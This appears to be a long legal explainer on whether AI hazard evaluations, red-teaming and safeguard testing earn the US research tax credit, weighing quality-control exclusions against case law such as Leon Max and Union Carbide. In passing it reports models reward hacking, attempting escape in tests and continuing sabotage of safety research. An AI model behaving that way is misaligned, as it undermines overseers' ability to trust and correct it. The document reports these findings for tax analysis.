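# Model Evaluations and Red-Teaming under the Research Credit: Research or Quality Control Testing

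## The research credit and the testing of AI models

The research credit is a US federal tax credit for companies that increase their spending on research. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code provides the credit for experimentation but excludes routine testing for quality control and anything a company does to a product after commercial production begins. Companies that develop AI models spend heavily on testing them to learn what the models can do and how they might cause harm. Tax law has not settled how much of that testing counts as research.

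Suppose a developer runs the same hazard tests on its fifth model before release that it ran on its fourth: questions about making pathogens, hacking exercises, and attempts to talk the model out of a refusal. The tests cost $30 million, which the developer claims as research. The case is hard because the developer and an examiner from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could each describe the tests fairly. The developer argues that nobody knew what the fifth model would do until the tests had run. The examiner could reply that the company puts every model through this fixed procedure before release, much as a factory inspects finished goods.

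Legislators who wanted to subsidise AI safety directly would face a version of the same problem. A tax credit for safety spending, which no US law yet provides, would have a different purpose from the research credit. A test might still be worth paying for if engineers learn nothing new from it but it keeps a dangerous model off the market.

### What the credit pays

Congress created the research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure and made it permanent in 2015. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a company can compute the credit in either of two ways. Both methods give a credit only for spending above a base amount.

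Under the regular method, the credit is 20% of the year's qualified spending above a base amount. The base is a fixed percentage of the company's average gross receipts over the previous four years, but it cannot be less than half of the current year's qualified spending. Nearly every company's base is at that minimum, so the credit is usually 10% of the year's qualified spending. Under the simplified method, the credit is 14% of the year's qualified spending above half of the company's average qualified spending over the previous three years. A company with no qualified spending in those years gets 6% of the current year's qualified spending instead.

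For the developer with the $30 million test bill, the regular method at its floor yields a credit of $3 million. The simplified method yields $4.2 million at first but reduces later credits. The $30 million raises the three-year average by $10 million in each of the next three years, which raises the base by $5 million and cuts each of those years' credits by $0.7 million. That leaves $2.1 million, or 7% of the cost, and somewhat more after discounting the later losses. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate of the simplified method at about 8%, and the average across both methods at 8.2%.

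Qualified spending covers mainly researchers' wages, supplies and payments to outside contractors. It generally excludes equipment and buildings, so servers that a developer buys for its tests would not count. Payments to outside testers count only in part, because GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* defines contract research expenses as 65% of what a company pays anyone other than an employee for qualified research. A company that owes no income tax gets nothing from the credit that year, but it can carry an unused credit forward for up to 20 years.

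These percentages are modest, but Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the credit to cost $188.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, more than any other corporate tax break except one. In 2013, the latest year with data, large corporations, those with receipts of $250 million or more, filed 14% of the claims and received 85% of the money.

### What counts as qualified research

Work earns the credit only if it is qualified research, meaning that it meets every requirement of section 41(d)(1) and falls under none of the exclusions. The Treasury explains the requirements in a regulation, section 1.41-4, which eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* reproduces as it stood on 18 August 2026. In plain words they are these:

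- The cost has to be a research or experimental cost of the kind that a company may deduct under a neighbouring provision, formerly section 174 and now, for research in the United States, section 174A.
- The company has to be seeking information that is technological in nature, and it must intend to use that information in developing a new or improved business component. A business component is a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company will sell or use.
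- Substantially all of the work (at least 80%, under the regulation) has to belong to a process of experimentation. The aim must be better function, performance, reliability or quality, and not a matter of style or taste.

A process of experimentation has three parts. The company identifies an uncertainty about the business component, identifies one or more alternatives that might resolve it, and evaluates those alternatives, for instance by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The uncertainty can be about whether the company can build the component, what method would work, or what design is appropriate.

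The Treasury illustrates the idea with two companies that need software to spread web traffic across several servers. One company picks a standard round-robin method without testing anything else, so its work fails the requirement. The other company's traffic is too volatile for existing algorithms. Its work qualifies because it designs several new ones and tests them systematically to find out what will work.

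The research credit does not require a company to learn anything new to its field or to succeed, and the company may rely on existing technology. But using computers to process data does not establish that research has taken place, so a developer cannot qualify merely by showing that its tests run on thousands of processors.

AI testing easily meets some of these requirements, since it relies on computer science and a model is plainly a product or a piece of software. The uncertainty requirement is harder to meet. The regulation concerns uncertainty about how to develop a component or what its design should be, whereas developers are often unsure what a new model can do. A hazard test on a finished model may settle what the model can do without bearing on how to build it. If the results lead engineers to change the training or the safeguards (the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour,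 such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs), the test looks much more like part of an experiment.

### The exclusions that bear on testing

Work that satisfies every requirement still earns nothing if it falls under an exclusion. Several of those in section 41(d)(4) and the regulation could catch spending on AI tests:

- Research after commercial production begins. In general that point arrives when the component is ready for sale or use, or meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. The Treasury also deems certain activities to fall after it, including trial production runs and "debugging flaws in a business component".
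- Routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control, which in essence means checking whether particular units conform to specified parameters, as opposed to checking whether the design is appropriate.
- Routine data collection. A log of every answer that a model gives to a standard set of questions could look like this.
- Market research and testing. A developer that shows users two answers and records which one they prefer is at some risk here, and more so if the difference is one of tone.
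- Adapting an existing component to a particular customer's needs, which could cover tests of a model that the developer has adjusted for one bank or one hospital.
- Research outside the United States.

Testing also requires software to give the model tasks and score its responses. The regulation sets a higher standard for software that a company writes for its own general and administrative functions, which include risk management and government compliance. Test software written for engineers would normally fall outside that category. Software built mainly to satisfy a regulator is more likely to fall within it, but even then the higher standard does not apply if the testing that the software supports is itself qualified research.

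### The 2025 tax act and the older regulations

Congress has rewritten the requirement about deductible costs twice since the Treasury wrote its regulation. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's copy of section 41, *Credit for increasing research activities*, give the earlier versions. Until the tax act of 2017, the requirement covered research whose costs a company could treat as "expenses under section 174". The 2017 act changed this to "specified research or experimental expenditures under section 174". In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act moved domestic research into a new section 174A. *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA* (Levy and Christenson, 2025) quotes the current requirement, under which costs must be "treated as domestic research or experimental expenditures under section 174A". This change applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2024.

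For a developer, the practical difference is mostly timing. From 2022 to 2024, a company had to spread its deduction for domestic research costs over five years. Calling a hazard test research could earn the credit but delayed the deduction, so a developer that could defend calling the test an ordinary running cost had a reason to do so. Section 174A removes that reason by restoring the immediate deduction. Congress also brought back an older rule that a company must either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or claim a smaller credit.

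Tax lawyers disagree slightly about how much the new wording changes. Levy and Christenson list it among the act's conforming amendments and say that section 174A covers the same expenditures as section 174. Morgan Lewis, in *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025), counts it as a substantive change that Congress placed among conforming ones. The second view is worth taking seriously because the old requirement covered costs that "may be treated" as research expenditures, while the new one covers costs that "are treated" that way. On a strict reading, a developer that reports its hazard tests on its tax return as a compliance cost could not also claim the credit for them, even if they would otherwise have qualified as research.

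As of August 2026, the regulation still referred to costs that a company may treat as expenses under section 174, the phrase from before 2017, and still cited section 1.174-2 for the definition of research costs. The Treasury evidently left this wording unchanged through both amendments.

The older rules very probably still govern AI testing. The 2025 act amended only the first requirement in section 41(d). It did not change the provisions on experimentation and the exclusions, which decide most disputes about testing, and the regulation interprets those provisions as before. The only doubt is about the reference to section 174. If section 174A has the same scope, the definition in section 1.174-2 should still apply.

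The IRS has said little that would settle the point. Its Revenue Procedure 2025-28 covers elections, amended returns and changes of accounting method, according to Financial Planning's *IRS offers guidance on R&D expensing changes under OBBBA*. In February 2026 the IRS revised the instructions for Form 6765, which companies use to claim the credit. KPMG's *Final updated instructions for Form 6765* (2026) lists a new section on domestic research expenditures among the changes, but Crowe's *IRS Revises Form 6765 Instructions for OBBBA* (2026) notes that the instructions contain no new substantive rules for section 174A. Later that month the American Institute of CPAs was still asking for more guidance, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Pushes Treasury Department, IRS for Additional R&E Expensing Guidance* (2026), but its request concerned how companies spread their deductions, not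 what counts as a test.

### How developers test a frontier model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Capability evaluations include the hazard tests in the opening example and ordinary tests of coding or mathematics. Behavioural evaluations test for tendencies such as dishonesty or exceeding the limits a user has set. Safeguard tests measure how often a filter or a trained refusal stops a harmful request, and how often it blocks a harmless one. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with people or other models searching for ways to make the model fail or cause harm.

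Developers collect many of their evaluations into an evaluation suite, a fixed set that they rerun on each new version of the model. Some of those versions are checkpoints, copies saved partway through training. The last is the release candidate, which the developer proposes to release if it passes final tests.

Anthropic's system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 is one example. Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2, open to everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, for organisations that apply for access.

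The card groups its tests by subject, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the same order section by section. The card summarizes the training, then reports the evaluations that Anthropic runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. These evaluations cover biological threats and the model's ability to speed up AI research. Cybersecurity comes next, then safeguards, then the model's safety when it acts as an agent, including its resistance to prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a web page or file that the model will read). A long part on alignment follows, covering tests of honesty, attempts to escape from a closed test environment, and studies of the model's internal workings.

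The work was done in a different order, and that order matters more for tax purposes. Some of the alignment findings come from training, when Anthropic looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Others come from pilot use before general release. The card also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the model's capabilities, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests. A developer that paid for such outside work could count at most 65% of a fee for qualified research done in the United States and nothing for research done in Britain.

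A single evaluation can take hundreds of hours of participants' time. One Anthropic biology trial had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Sixteen participants worked on each scenario with the model's help for up to 16 hours, a total of up to 512 hours before grading. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk.

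The figure for Opus 5.5 makes the trial similar to the case of the fifth model and the fourth, because Anthropic applied the same measure to more than one model. Much of the result's usefulness comes from that comparison. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what score would have triggered the threshold. This matters for tax too, because it is hard to describe a trial as a check against specified parameters if nobody has specified them.

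Tests of this sort are repeated at short intervals. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and another *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models on 1 September, so the November release was the third in five months. The 5.1 card refers to a standard set of safety evaluations and compares the results with those of earlier models. But the tests can also change the product. In June, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had got worse in some respects and dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

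OpenAI tests on a larger scale when the testing can be automated. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated how the model would handle more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. According to its system card, OpenAI built some of its alignment evaluations only after training. Those evaluations cannot have guided the training, though they may have guided the safeguards or the decision to release the model.

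Developers continue testing a model after its release. Customers reach the model through servers, a system prompt and filters, so the developer also checks whether the running service behaves as the tested version did. Of all the work described here, this comes closest to inspecting units as they leave a factory. Monitoring is a separate, continuing expense. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and says that monitoring helps it find ways to improve alignment. Some of what OpenAI spends on monitoring one product after it goes on sale may therefore help improve the next.

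### The absence of direct authority

As of 2026, no court decision, IRS ruling or regulation appears to apply the exclusions to AI evaluations or red-teaming. The closest discussion is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), where KPMG tax specialists Ajay Wanchoo and Hogan Humphries consider programmers who write code with AI tools. They found no guidance or case law even on that more common practice, and they rely on the general requirements of section 41. A developer with a bill for hazard tests has to do the same, with help from the regulation's examples and court decisions on testing in other industries.

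*Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS has intensified its scrutiny of research credit claims in recent years. Form 6765 now has a Section G, in which companies report their research by business component. The developer with the $30 million bill would have to say which component the tests were meant to improve: the fifth model, the safeguards around it, or the evaluation suite. If it names the model, the examiner will want to know what the engineers were still undecided about when the tests began.

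## What counts as quality control testing

An examiner could most quickly refuse the $30 million claim by calling the hazard tests quality control. Two Treasury regulations, one under section 174 and one under section 41, exclude quality control testing, and the developer has to satisfy both.

### The two regulations

The definition of quality control testing comes from the regulation under section 174, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.174-2 Definition of research and experimental expenditures*. It covers checks on whether "particular units of materials or products conform to specified parameters", but not tests of whether the product's design is appropriate.

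The regulation under section 41 does not define quality control testing. In the eCFR copy, the exclusion is a single line, "routine or ordinary testing or inspections for quality control", listed right after "routine data collections".

The missing design clause could matter because an examiner might concede that a hazard test examines a model's design, and so is not quality control under section 174, but argue that the test is routine and therefore still excluded under section 41. The wording gives that argument little support. "Routine or ordinary" describes testing for quality control, so a test with some other purpose falls outside the exclusion even if it is routine. *Aerospace industry* (2005), an IRS guide for its own examiners, likewise puts development testing outside the section 41 exclusion because the purpose of such testing is to prove that a design is adequate. The guide is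 not legal precedent, but it suggests that the distinction between units and designs applies under both regulations.

### Why the Treasury protected design tests

From 1957, the regulation excluded ordinary testing for quality control without explaining the phrase. In 1993, the Treasury proposed a clearer definition of research. According to the IRS's *Research or Experimental Expenditures* (1994), several commenters asked the Treasury to confirm that validation testing, which checks whether a design works as the company intended, would count as research. The Treasury added the design clause in response.

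That history matters for AI because validation, as the commenters used the term, compares a design with objectives set in advance. The Treasury evidently accepted that a company can test against a target and still be doing research.

Comments on the proposed rule led to a second change in 1994. The proposed rule recognised uncertainty only about whether a company could make a product, or by what method. Commenters objected that this might exclude a company that was sure of success but had not yet worked out the design, so the final rule also recognises uncertainty about the appropriate design. An AI developer may be confident of eventually reaching a releasable model and still not know which safeguards the model will need.

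The Treasury renumbered the definition in 2014 without changing its words, and added examples. In one, from the IRS's *Research Expenditures* (2014), a company builds a custom machine, and a component fails a quality control test because its design is wrong. The company spends $8,000 redesigning and retesting the component, then $2,000 producing the new one. The $8,000 is a research cost and the $2,000 is not. The example gives no figure for the quality control test that exposed the fault, and its total for research costs does not appear to include one, so a quality control test can lead to research without counting as research itself.

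Another of the 2014 examples shows that a company can test a design by testing particular objects. Before mass production, a manufacturer builds several models of a new product and exposes them to heat, cold, submersion and vibration. The cost of building all the models is a research cost, even if the manufacturer tests more than one in the same environment, because it wants to learn about their shared design.

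### The paint nozzles

The section 41 regulation illustrates quality control with a company that makes blue widgets and wants to make green ones. The company chooses a green paint, but has to change its painting process because the new paint has different characteristics. The manufacturer of its spraying machines advises it to buy new nozzles. The company buys them and tests whether they work as the manufacturer specified.

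The Treasury gives two reasons why none of this is qualified research. The company did not evaluate alternatives, because the manufacturer had already removed the uncertainty about how to change the process. The nozzle tests are also "in the nature of routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control". They closely fit the section 174 definition too, since the company checked particular nozzles against a specification.

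The equivalent for an AI developer would be to buy a content filter from another company and confirm that it blocks what the seller promised. If the filter works badly with the developer's model and the developer's engineers have to try several ways of rebuilding it, that work may be research. In a second example in the same regulation, a tyre maker needs a new kind of belt for its production equipment and runs engineering tests on several designs, which may be research. It then makes a set of belts to the winning design and tests them "to make sure they were manufactured correctly". Those later tests do not qualify for the credit, although the Treasury excludes them as work after commercial production and not as quality control. The two exclusions will often overlap because a company usually inspects units after it has finished the design.

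### Units and designs in AI

A factory inspects its products because they vary. One weld is weaker than the next, or a batch of steel is too brittle. Copies of an AI model do not vary like this. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a computer can confirm that two copies match without querying the model. If a developer tests one copy for its knowledge of pathogens, the result should hold for every identical copy that runs in the same way, so most evaluations test the design rather than the individual copy.

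A developer normally trains a frontier model once and then sells the use of it, so the model is the product and training is part of designing it. An examiner could argue that the real design is the training recipe and each trained model is a unit it produces. This argument has some support, because training involves chance and two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models. But it would fit better if a developer used one fixed procedure to produce hundreds of customised models, one for each client, and checked every one against the same minimum scores.

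Checks on the running service come closer to unit inspection, because a model does not always run in the form that the developer approved. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, to make it cheaper to run. They may also serve it on several kinds of chip, each with its own software. These differences can slightly alter the model's answers, so the developer may rerun some evaluations before customers use a copy, to check that it behaves like the approved model. The copy is then like the unit under inspection, and the approved model's scores supply the specified parameters. If the copy fails, engineers will look for a fault in how they compressed or served it and probably won't change the approved model.

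Some of this work may still concern design. Engineers who compare four compression methods to see which best preserves the model's refusals are choosing a design for the compressed version. Once they have chosen a method, checking each new deployment against the approved scores is inspection.

The IRS makes a roughly similar distinction in its *Audit guidelines on the application of the process of experimentation*, which rank software work by how likely it is not to qualify as research. Developing artificial intelligence is low-risk. Modifying a product to run on another company's platform is high-risk, and usually involves running that company's validation tests and fixing the problems they reveal. The guidelines are not an official statement of law, and they rate such work high-risk mainly because it lacks experimentation. Even so, a developer that moves a finished model to a new chip and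 reruns its evaluations should expect an examiner to treat the work as high-risk.

### *Leon Max* and the garment tests

A Tax Court case about women's clothing is the best guide to how a judge might treat a set of standard tests. Judge Buch (2021), in *Leon Max v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, denied a fashion designer $748,955 in research credits for 2011 and 2012. The designer's company made up to a million garments a month in 2012, and it tested fabrics before using them:

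- For shrinkage, testers drew a ten-inch square on the fabric, steamed or washed it, and measured the square again.
- For colour, they rubbed the fabric against white cloth in a hand-cranked machine for 20 seconds and compared the stain with standard swatches.
- For strength, they tugged at a seam, which took about three seconds.

Some of the standards came from industry bodies and federal agencies, and others from the company itself. It did not use fabrics that failed.

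Max argued that the garment tests checked whether a design was appropriate. He relied on *Research and Experimentation Expense* (2000), an internal IRS legal memorandum about a medical device maker. The IRS lawyers concluded that tests to verify the device's design and assembly, shelf life and build quality were not quality control, even though the company had already settled the specifications. Buch noted that such memoranda are not precedent, and he thought the purpose of the garment tests was clear. The garment company had fixed the parameters that a fabric must meet, and it ran "standardized, regular" tests to ensure that each fabric met them. An examiner could describe an evaluation suite in almost the same terms.

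The ruling on quality control is weaker than it looks, however. Buch found that the shrink test changed the garments' dimensions, since patternmakers enlarged the pattern by 8% if a fabric shrank by 8%. He did not discuss this when he ruled on quality control. Earlier in the opinion, he gave a better reason for refusing the credit, which was that washing cloth to see whether it shrinks is a common solution to a common problem and resolves no real uncertainty. He also found that the company did not rely on science or engineering, that much of its work concerned style, and that it had not followed a process of experimentation. Max would have lost even without the ruling on quality control. The decision is also a memorandum opinion, which does not bind other Tax Court judges.

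In *Tax Court's Scorched-Earth Opinion Disallows Research Credits for Dress Design Activities*, the tax lawyers Opper and Riehl think Buch might have been right to deny the credit for lack of experimentation, but that he confused experimental testing with quality control. In their view, quality control begins only after a company has designed both the product and the system for producing it, and checks that the company is making what it designed. They add that whether a test is quality control doesn't depend on where the test comes from. Engineers devise their own analyses of how a product might fail while they are still designing it, and a test that the government requires can be an experiment.

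They are right about the source of the standard, since the definition refers to specified parameters but not to who must specify them. Buch did not really disagree, since he treated the company's own standards and the industry's the same way. The dispute is over whether a fixed standard is enough to make a test quality control. The 1994 amendment favours the critics on this point, because the commenters had asked about tests against fixed objectives.

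The source of a standard can still be evidence. In the nozzle example, the manufacturer's specification mattered because the manufacturer had already answered the design question. If a regulator requires a test, an examiner can fairly ask what the developer's engineers still had to decide.

The facts of *Leon Max* also differ from most AI testing. The company bought its fabric from textile mills and used the tests to decide whether a fabric was good enough. The definition expressly covers units of materials as well as products. An AI developer does something similar when it screens a purchased dataset or checks another company's model before building on it. The developer's own new model is harder to describe as a material under inspection.

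### A release candidate and a fixed threshold

The hardest case combines a fixed standard with a new design. Suppose the developer's year-old safety policy allows a release only if the model's safeguards stop at least 99% of a standard set of dangerous biology requests. The release candidate for the fifth model stops 97%, so the developer holds it back.

The examiner can make a respectable argument that this is conformity testing. The developer specified 99% before the candidate existed. The result is a pass or a fail, and the testers are not choosing between designs or asking whether 99% is the right figure. The company would run the same test on any candidate, and under Buch's reasoning that might be enough to make it conformity testing.

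The developer can reply that it has no particular unit to inspect. The 97% score describes the design, and every copy of the model would share the weakness. When a unit fails inspection, a manufacturer scraps or repairs it and keeps making the product to the same design, whereas this developer has to change the model or its safeguards.

IRS guidance supports the developer on this point. The IRS's aerospace guide distinguishes quality control from qualification testing, which it treats as research. In qualification testing, a manufacturer tests prototypes or other early items to determine whether they meet the design and performance specifications. Quality control means testing selected items after commercial production has begun, to see whether the production process is working. A release candidate is much more like the prototype, at least if commercial production has not yet begun.

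The developer's argument fits the text better. If every test against a fixed number were quality control, the words "particular units" would add nothing, and the design clause would protect very little, since engineers usually test a design against some requirement. The examiner's best authority would be a judge's ruling on purchased fabric, and that ruling was not needed to decide the case.

The developer's position depends on what its engineers did not know when they ran the test. In the medical device memorandum, the IRS lawyers wrote that the uncertainty must concern developing the product, not whether the regulator will approve it. The aerospace guide similarly says that the cost of certifying an aircraft with the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not count as qualified research. If the engineers already have good evidence that the safeguards stop 99% of the requests, and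 repeat the test only to complete the file that the safety policy requires, they are no longer finding out whether the design is appropriate.

A developer whose first test is found to be quality control can still rely on the custom machine example for the work that followed. Suppose it spent $2 million on the test that produced the 97% score, then $5 million reworking the filter and testing the new versions. Under the example's reasoning, the $5 million would be a research cost. To claim the credit for it, the developer would still have to show that the work was part of a process of experimentation.

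## When an evaluation is an experiment and when it is only a measurement

A hazard test that is not quality control may still not be an experiment, because many evaluations are run only to find out what a model does. Whether such an evaluation counts as research depends on what the developer was uncertain about and what it did with the result.

### What the company has to be uncertain about

Under the regulation in the eCFR, uncertainty about any one of capability, method or appropriate design is enough. A federal district court once held that only uncertainty about whether something could be done at all would count. According to The Tax Adviser's *Defending R&D Credits* (2010), an appeals court reversed that decision in June 2009 because the lower court had relied on authorities that Treasury regulations had superseded.

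The test is objective and depends on the information available to the company, so an engineer's sincere doubt does not count if the company already had the answer. The doubt must also be of the right kind. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder claimed the credit for 11 vessels of kinds it had never built before. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished uncertainty about developing or improving a product from the ordinary uncertainty of building anything, such as whether a weld will hold. It also read "development" to mean more than construction, so the company must be aiming at some advance in the product. Similarly, an AI developer will not qualify by saying that it did not know whether a test run would finish on time.

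### Two meanings of "capability"

Lawyers and AI researchers use the word "capability" to mean different things. In the regulation, it means the developer's ability to build or improve the model, while in AI testing it means what the model can do, such as help someone grow a virus or break into a network. A developer can be certain that it can build a model without knowing what the model can do. The argument that nobody knew what the fifth model would do until the tests had run is therefore not enough to show uncertainty about capability in the regulation's sense.

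What a model can do may still bear on how to design it. Suppose a biology test shows that the fifth model gives novices far more help with a dangerous procedure than the fourth did. Several things have to be true before that result is part of an experiment on the model's design:

1. The result affects something that the developer wants from the product. Here it wants a model that the public can use without getting this kind of help, which is plausibly a matter of the model's function or quality.
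2. The developer still has a design choice to make. It might remove certain biology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of it.
3. The choice depends on the result. If the developer would install the same filter whatever the score, the test settles nothing about the design.
4. The engineers use the test to evaluate the options, and not merely to learn that they need one.

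A test can meet the first three conditions and still not qualify. Under the regulation, uncertainty about a component's design does not make all of the company's work on that component a process of experimentation.

A test that decides only whether to sell the model is harder to classify, because the developer is deciding whether to release one design rather than choosing between designs. In practice, though, engineers will usually return to work on the safeguards after a bad result, and the design will again be uncertain.

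### Data that nobody analysed

The United States Tax Court's *Union Carbide Corp., et al. v. Comm* (2009) is the fullest judicial discussion of the difference between measuring and experimenting. Union Carbide, a chemicals company, wanted about $8.4 million in additional credits for 1994 and 1995, based on 106 projects at its manufacturing plants. The company and the IRS agreed to try the five largest. Judge Goeke held that two were qualified research, and an appeals court affirmed his decision in 2012.

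Goeke described experimentation as a sequence in which the company forms a hypothesis about how a new alternative might work, tests it scientifically, analyses the results, and then refines or replaces the hypothesis. In his view, simple trial and error to confirm that a change meets the company's needs is not enough. This is arguably stricter than the regulation, which asks the company to evaluate "one or more alternatives" and accepts "systematic trial and error". Goeke answered that "systematic" implies a methodical series of trials. The Seventh Circuit has since adopted his view that the process requires the scientific method, so a developer should expect an examiner to rely on it.

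One of the projects that failed concerned an impurity called acetaldehyde. Union Carbide sold crude butadiene to Shell, which accepted no more than 100 parts per million of acetaldehyde in it. The equipment that removed the impurity needed periodic cleaning, which took about two weeks, and during cleaning the level rose to between 500 and 800. In June 1995, Union Carbide's engineers tried injecting sodium borohydride into a part of the plant that kept running. They knew it removed acetaldehyde from liquids but did not know how well it would work on a gas moving quickly through a full-sized plant. For about two weeks they measured the impurity every 12 hours, instead of the usual three times a week. The level stayed below 100, and the plant adopted the method.

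Goeke agreed that the engineers had faced uncertainty about both method and design. The project still did not qualify, because he found no evidence that anyone had analysed the measurements beyond noting that they were under the limit. The engineers adjusted the dose as they went, but they did not regularly record how much they injected and never worked out the best amount. The report the company offered as its analysis was written five months before the test. Goeke wrote that "data collection alone, no matter how extensive" is not a process of experimentation without meaningful analysis afterwards.

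Testing whether the release candidate stops the required 99% of dangerous biology requests could fail to count as an experiment for the same reason, even if it is not quality control. Suppose the candidate stops 99.3%, and the developer files the result and releases the model. The developer has set a limit and checked that its product met it, which is roughly what Union Carbide did.

A candidate that stops only 97% may put the developer in a better position to claim the credit, if its engineers study the failures. They might notice that most of the requests that got through were spread over several messages, and suspect that the filter was reading each message separately. They build a version that reads the whole conversation, run the same requests again, and count how many harmless requests the new filter blocks by mistake. This second run tests a hypothesis about the filter, even though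 it reuses the original requests. There is a good case that the original test is part of the experiment too, if the engineers intended from the start to learn from its failures. The case is weaker if they thought of it afterwards, because the regulation describes a process "designed to evaluate" alternatives.

A developer has a weaker claim to the research credit if it tried a single safeguard, which passed the first time, and investigated nothing further. A developer that tried several safeguards before choosing one can treat the successful final test as the end of that comparison.

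### Checking what a supplier promised

Union Carbide's largest project, with more than $43 million of claimed costs, failed at an earlier stage. Rubbery deposits were clogging a distillation column and the heaters attached to it. The supplier UOP studied the plant, recommended a product called GA-155, and advised Union Carbide on how to inject it. An engineer took readings for about 90 days. The heaters normally ran for two to three months between cleanings, but one ran for six months with GA-155.

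Goeke held that Union Carbide had no uncertainty to resolve, because UOP had done the research and Union Carbide had merely confirmed what UOP told it. He wrote that a company cannot create uncertainty by choosing to "turn its back on the available information".

This part of the decision is open to question. Goeke himself found that suppliers' products did not always work as promised, and that Union Carbide could not tell how well one would work in a particular plant without trying it there. GA-155 later caused severe fouling when the company used it in a second unit. The better explanation for the ruling may be that Union Carbide never intended to improve on the design UOP had suggested.

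Goeke accepted another project as qualified research, even though the treatment being tested never worked. The treatment, which came from Amoco, was meant to prevent coke, a carbon deposit, from building up in furnaces. The IRS argued that Union Carbide was only checking Amoco's claims, as it had checked UOP's. But Amoco was not yet licensing the treatment commercially and applied it for free. Union Carbide's engineers treated some of the furnace tubes and left others untreated for comparison. When the first attempt failed, they considered whether coke left over from an earlier cleaning had caused the failure, and repeated the treatment after a full shutdown.

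A developer that buys a content filter and only confirms the seller's figures resembles Union Carbide with GA-155. The developer has a better case if the filter is unproven and its own engineers run the model with and without the filter, as Union Carbide's engineers did with Amoco's treatment.

### A hazard study that varied nothing

The Union Carbide activity most like an AI hazard test is one the company did not want to call research. Some of its plants had refrigerated sections, called cold boxes, where compounds of nitrogen and oxygen could build up and form gums and salts that exploded when the equipment warmed. The company had long known of the danger and thawed its cold boxes about once a year, but it had never measured how much material accumulated or how fast.

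In February 1985, Union Carbide's engineers thawed a cold box in Texas City, measured what came out, and estimated that about 100 pounds had built up, in a form the scientist in charge had not expected. They repeated the thaw that July, adding a methanol wash to check for gums, and found less than three pounds and no gums. Later thaws in Texas City and at two other plants produced less than a pound or nothing at all. The scientist first advised thawing the Texas City equipment at least every 12 months, and later thought 24 months would be safe if the levels in the incoming gas stayed low. Union Carbide shared its first results with the rest of the industry, which set up a task group on the hazard.

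The study came before the court because it could raise Union Carbide's base, which depended on the company's research spending from 1984 to 1988. The law requires a company to classify spending consistently in the base years and the credit years. A higher base would have meant a smaller credit, so the IRS argued that the study was research, and Union Carbide argued that it was only data collection. An IRS expert put the cost of the ethylene the plants made in the periods before the thaws at about $443 million, roughly as much as all the research spending the company counted for those five years.

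The Tax Court agreed with the company. Goeke accepted that the study had "some elements of qualified research", because Union Carbide wanted to know whether it was thawing the equipment often enough. But he held that the company was maintaining its equipment, collecting data, and using the data "to set operating guidelines", not conducting an experiment.

He gave little more explanation than that, and a scientist might disagree with him. The engineers suspected that gums were forming and used the methanol wash to find out, which looks like testing a hypothesis by observation. An earlier finding in the opinion probably mattered more. The engineers did not change any variable before they measured the deposits. They let the plant run normally and recorded the result.

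An examiner could use this ruling against a developer that measures its new model's knowledge of pathogens and then looks up in its safety policy which existing set of protections to apply, because the developer would also be setting operating guidelines. Pointing to a serious hazard, a surprising result, or a benefit to the rest of the industry would not help, since Union Carbide's study had all three.

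The developer's best answer is that Union Carbide was not redesigning its cold boxes. Engineers who test a model during training are still deciding what the product will be, and a bad score may lead them to invent a new safeguard. If they use the score only to choose which existing safeguard to switch on, the developer's case is hard to distinguish from Union Carbide's.

A research credit claim may be easier to defend for inventing a measurement than for using it. Union Carbide's technical centre built a prototype instrument for the thaws, and Goeke did not consider whether building it was research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed for testing how models behave, and applies them to four models. A company that had to work out how to run such tests could name its evaluation suite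 as the business component and claim the work of designing it, even if each later run produced only a score.

### Scores and comparisons

Some evaluations compare models without testing any choice about how to build them. In one set of results, AISI found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, continued sabotage of safety research at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Successive models usually differ in many aspects of their training, so the result does not show which difference caused the higher rate or what Anthropic should change.

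Another AISI study, from October 2026, came closer to testing a design. It examined whether filtering the training data works as a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download, and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. For a company building such a model, filtering would be one of the alternatives, and the study would help it decide whether to rely on it.

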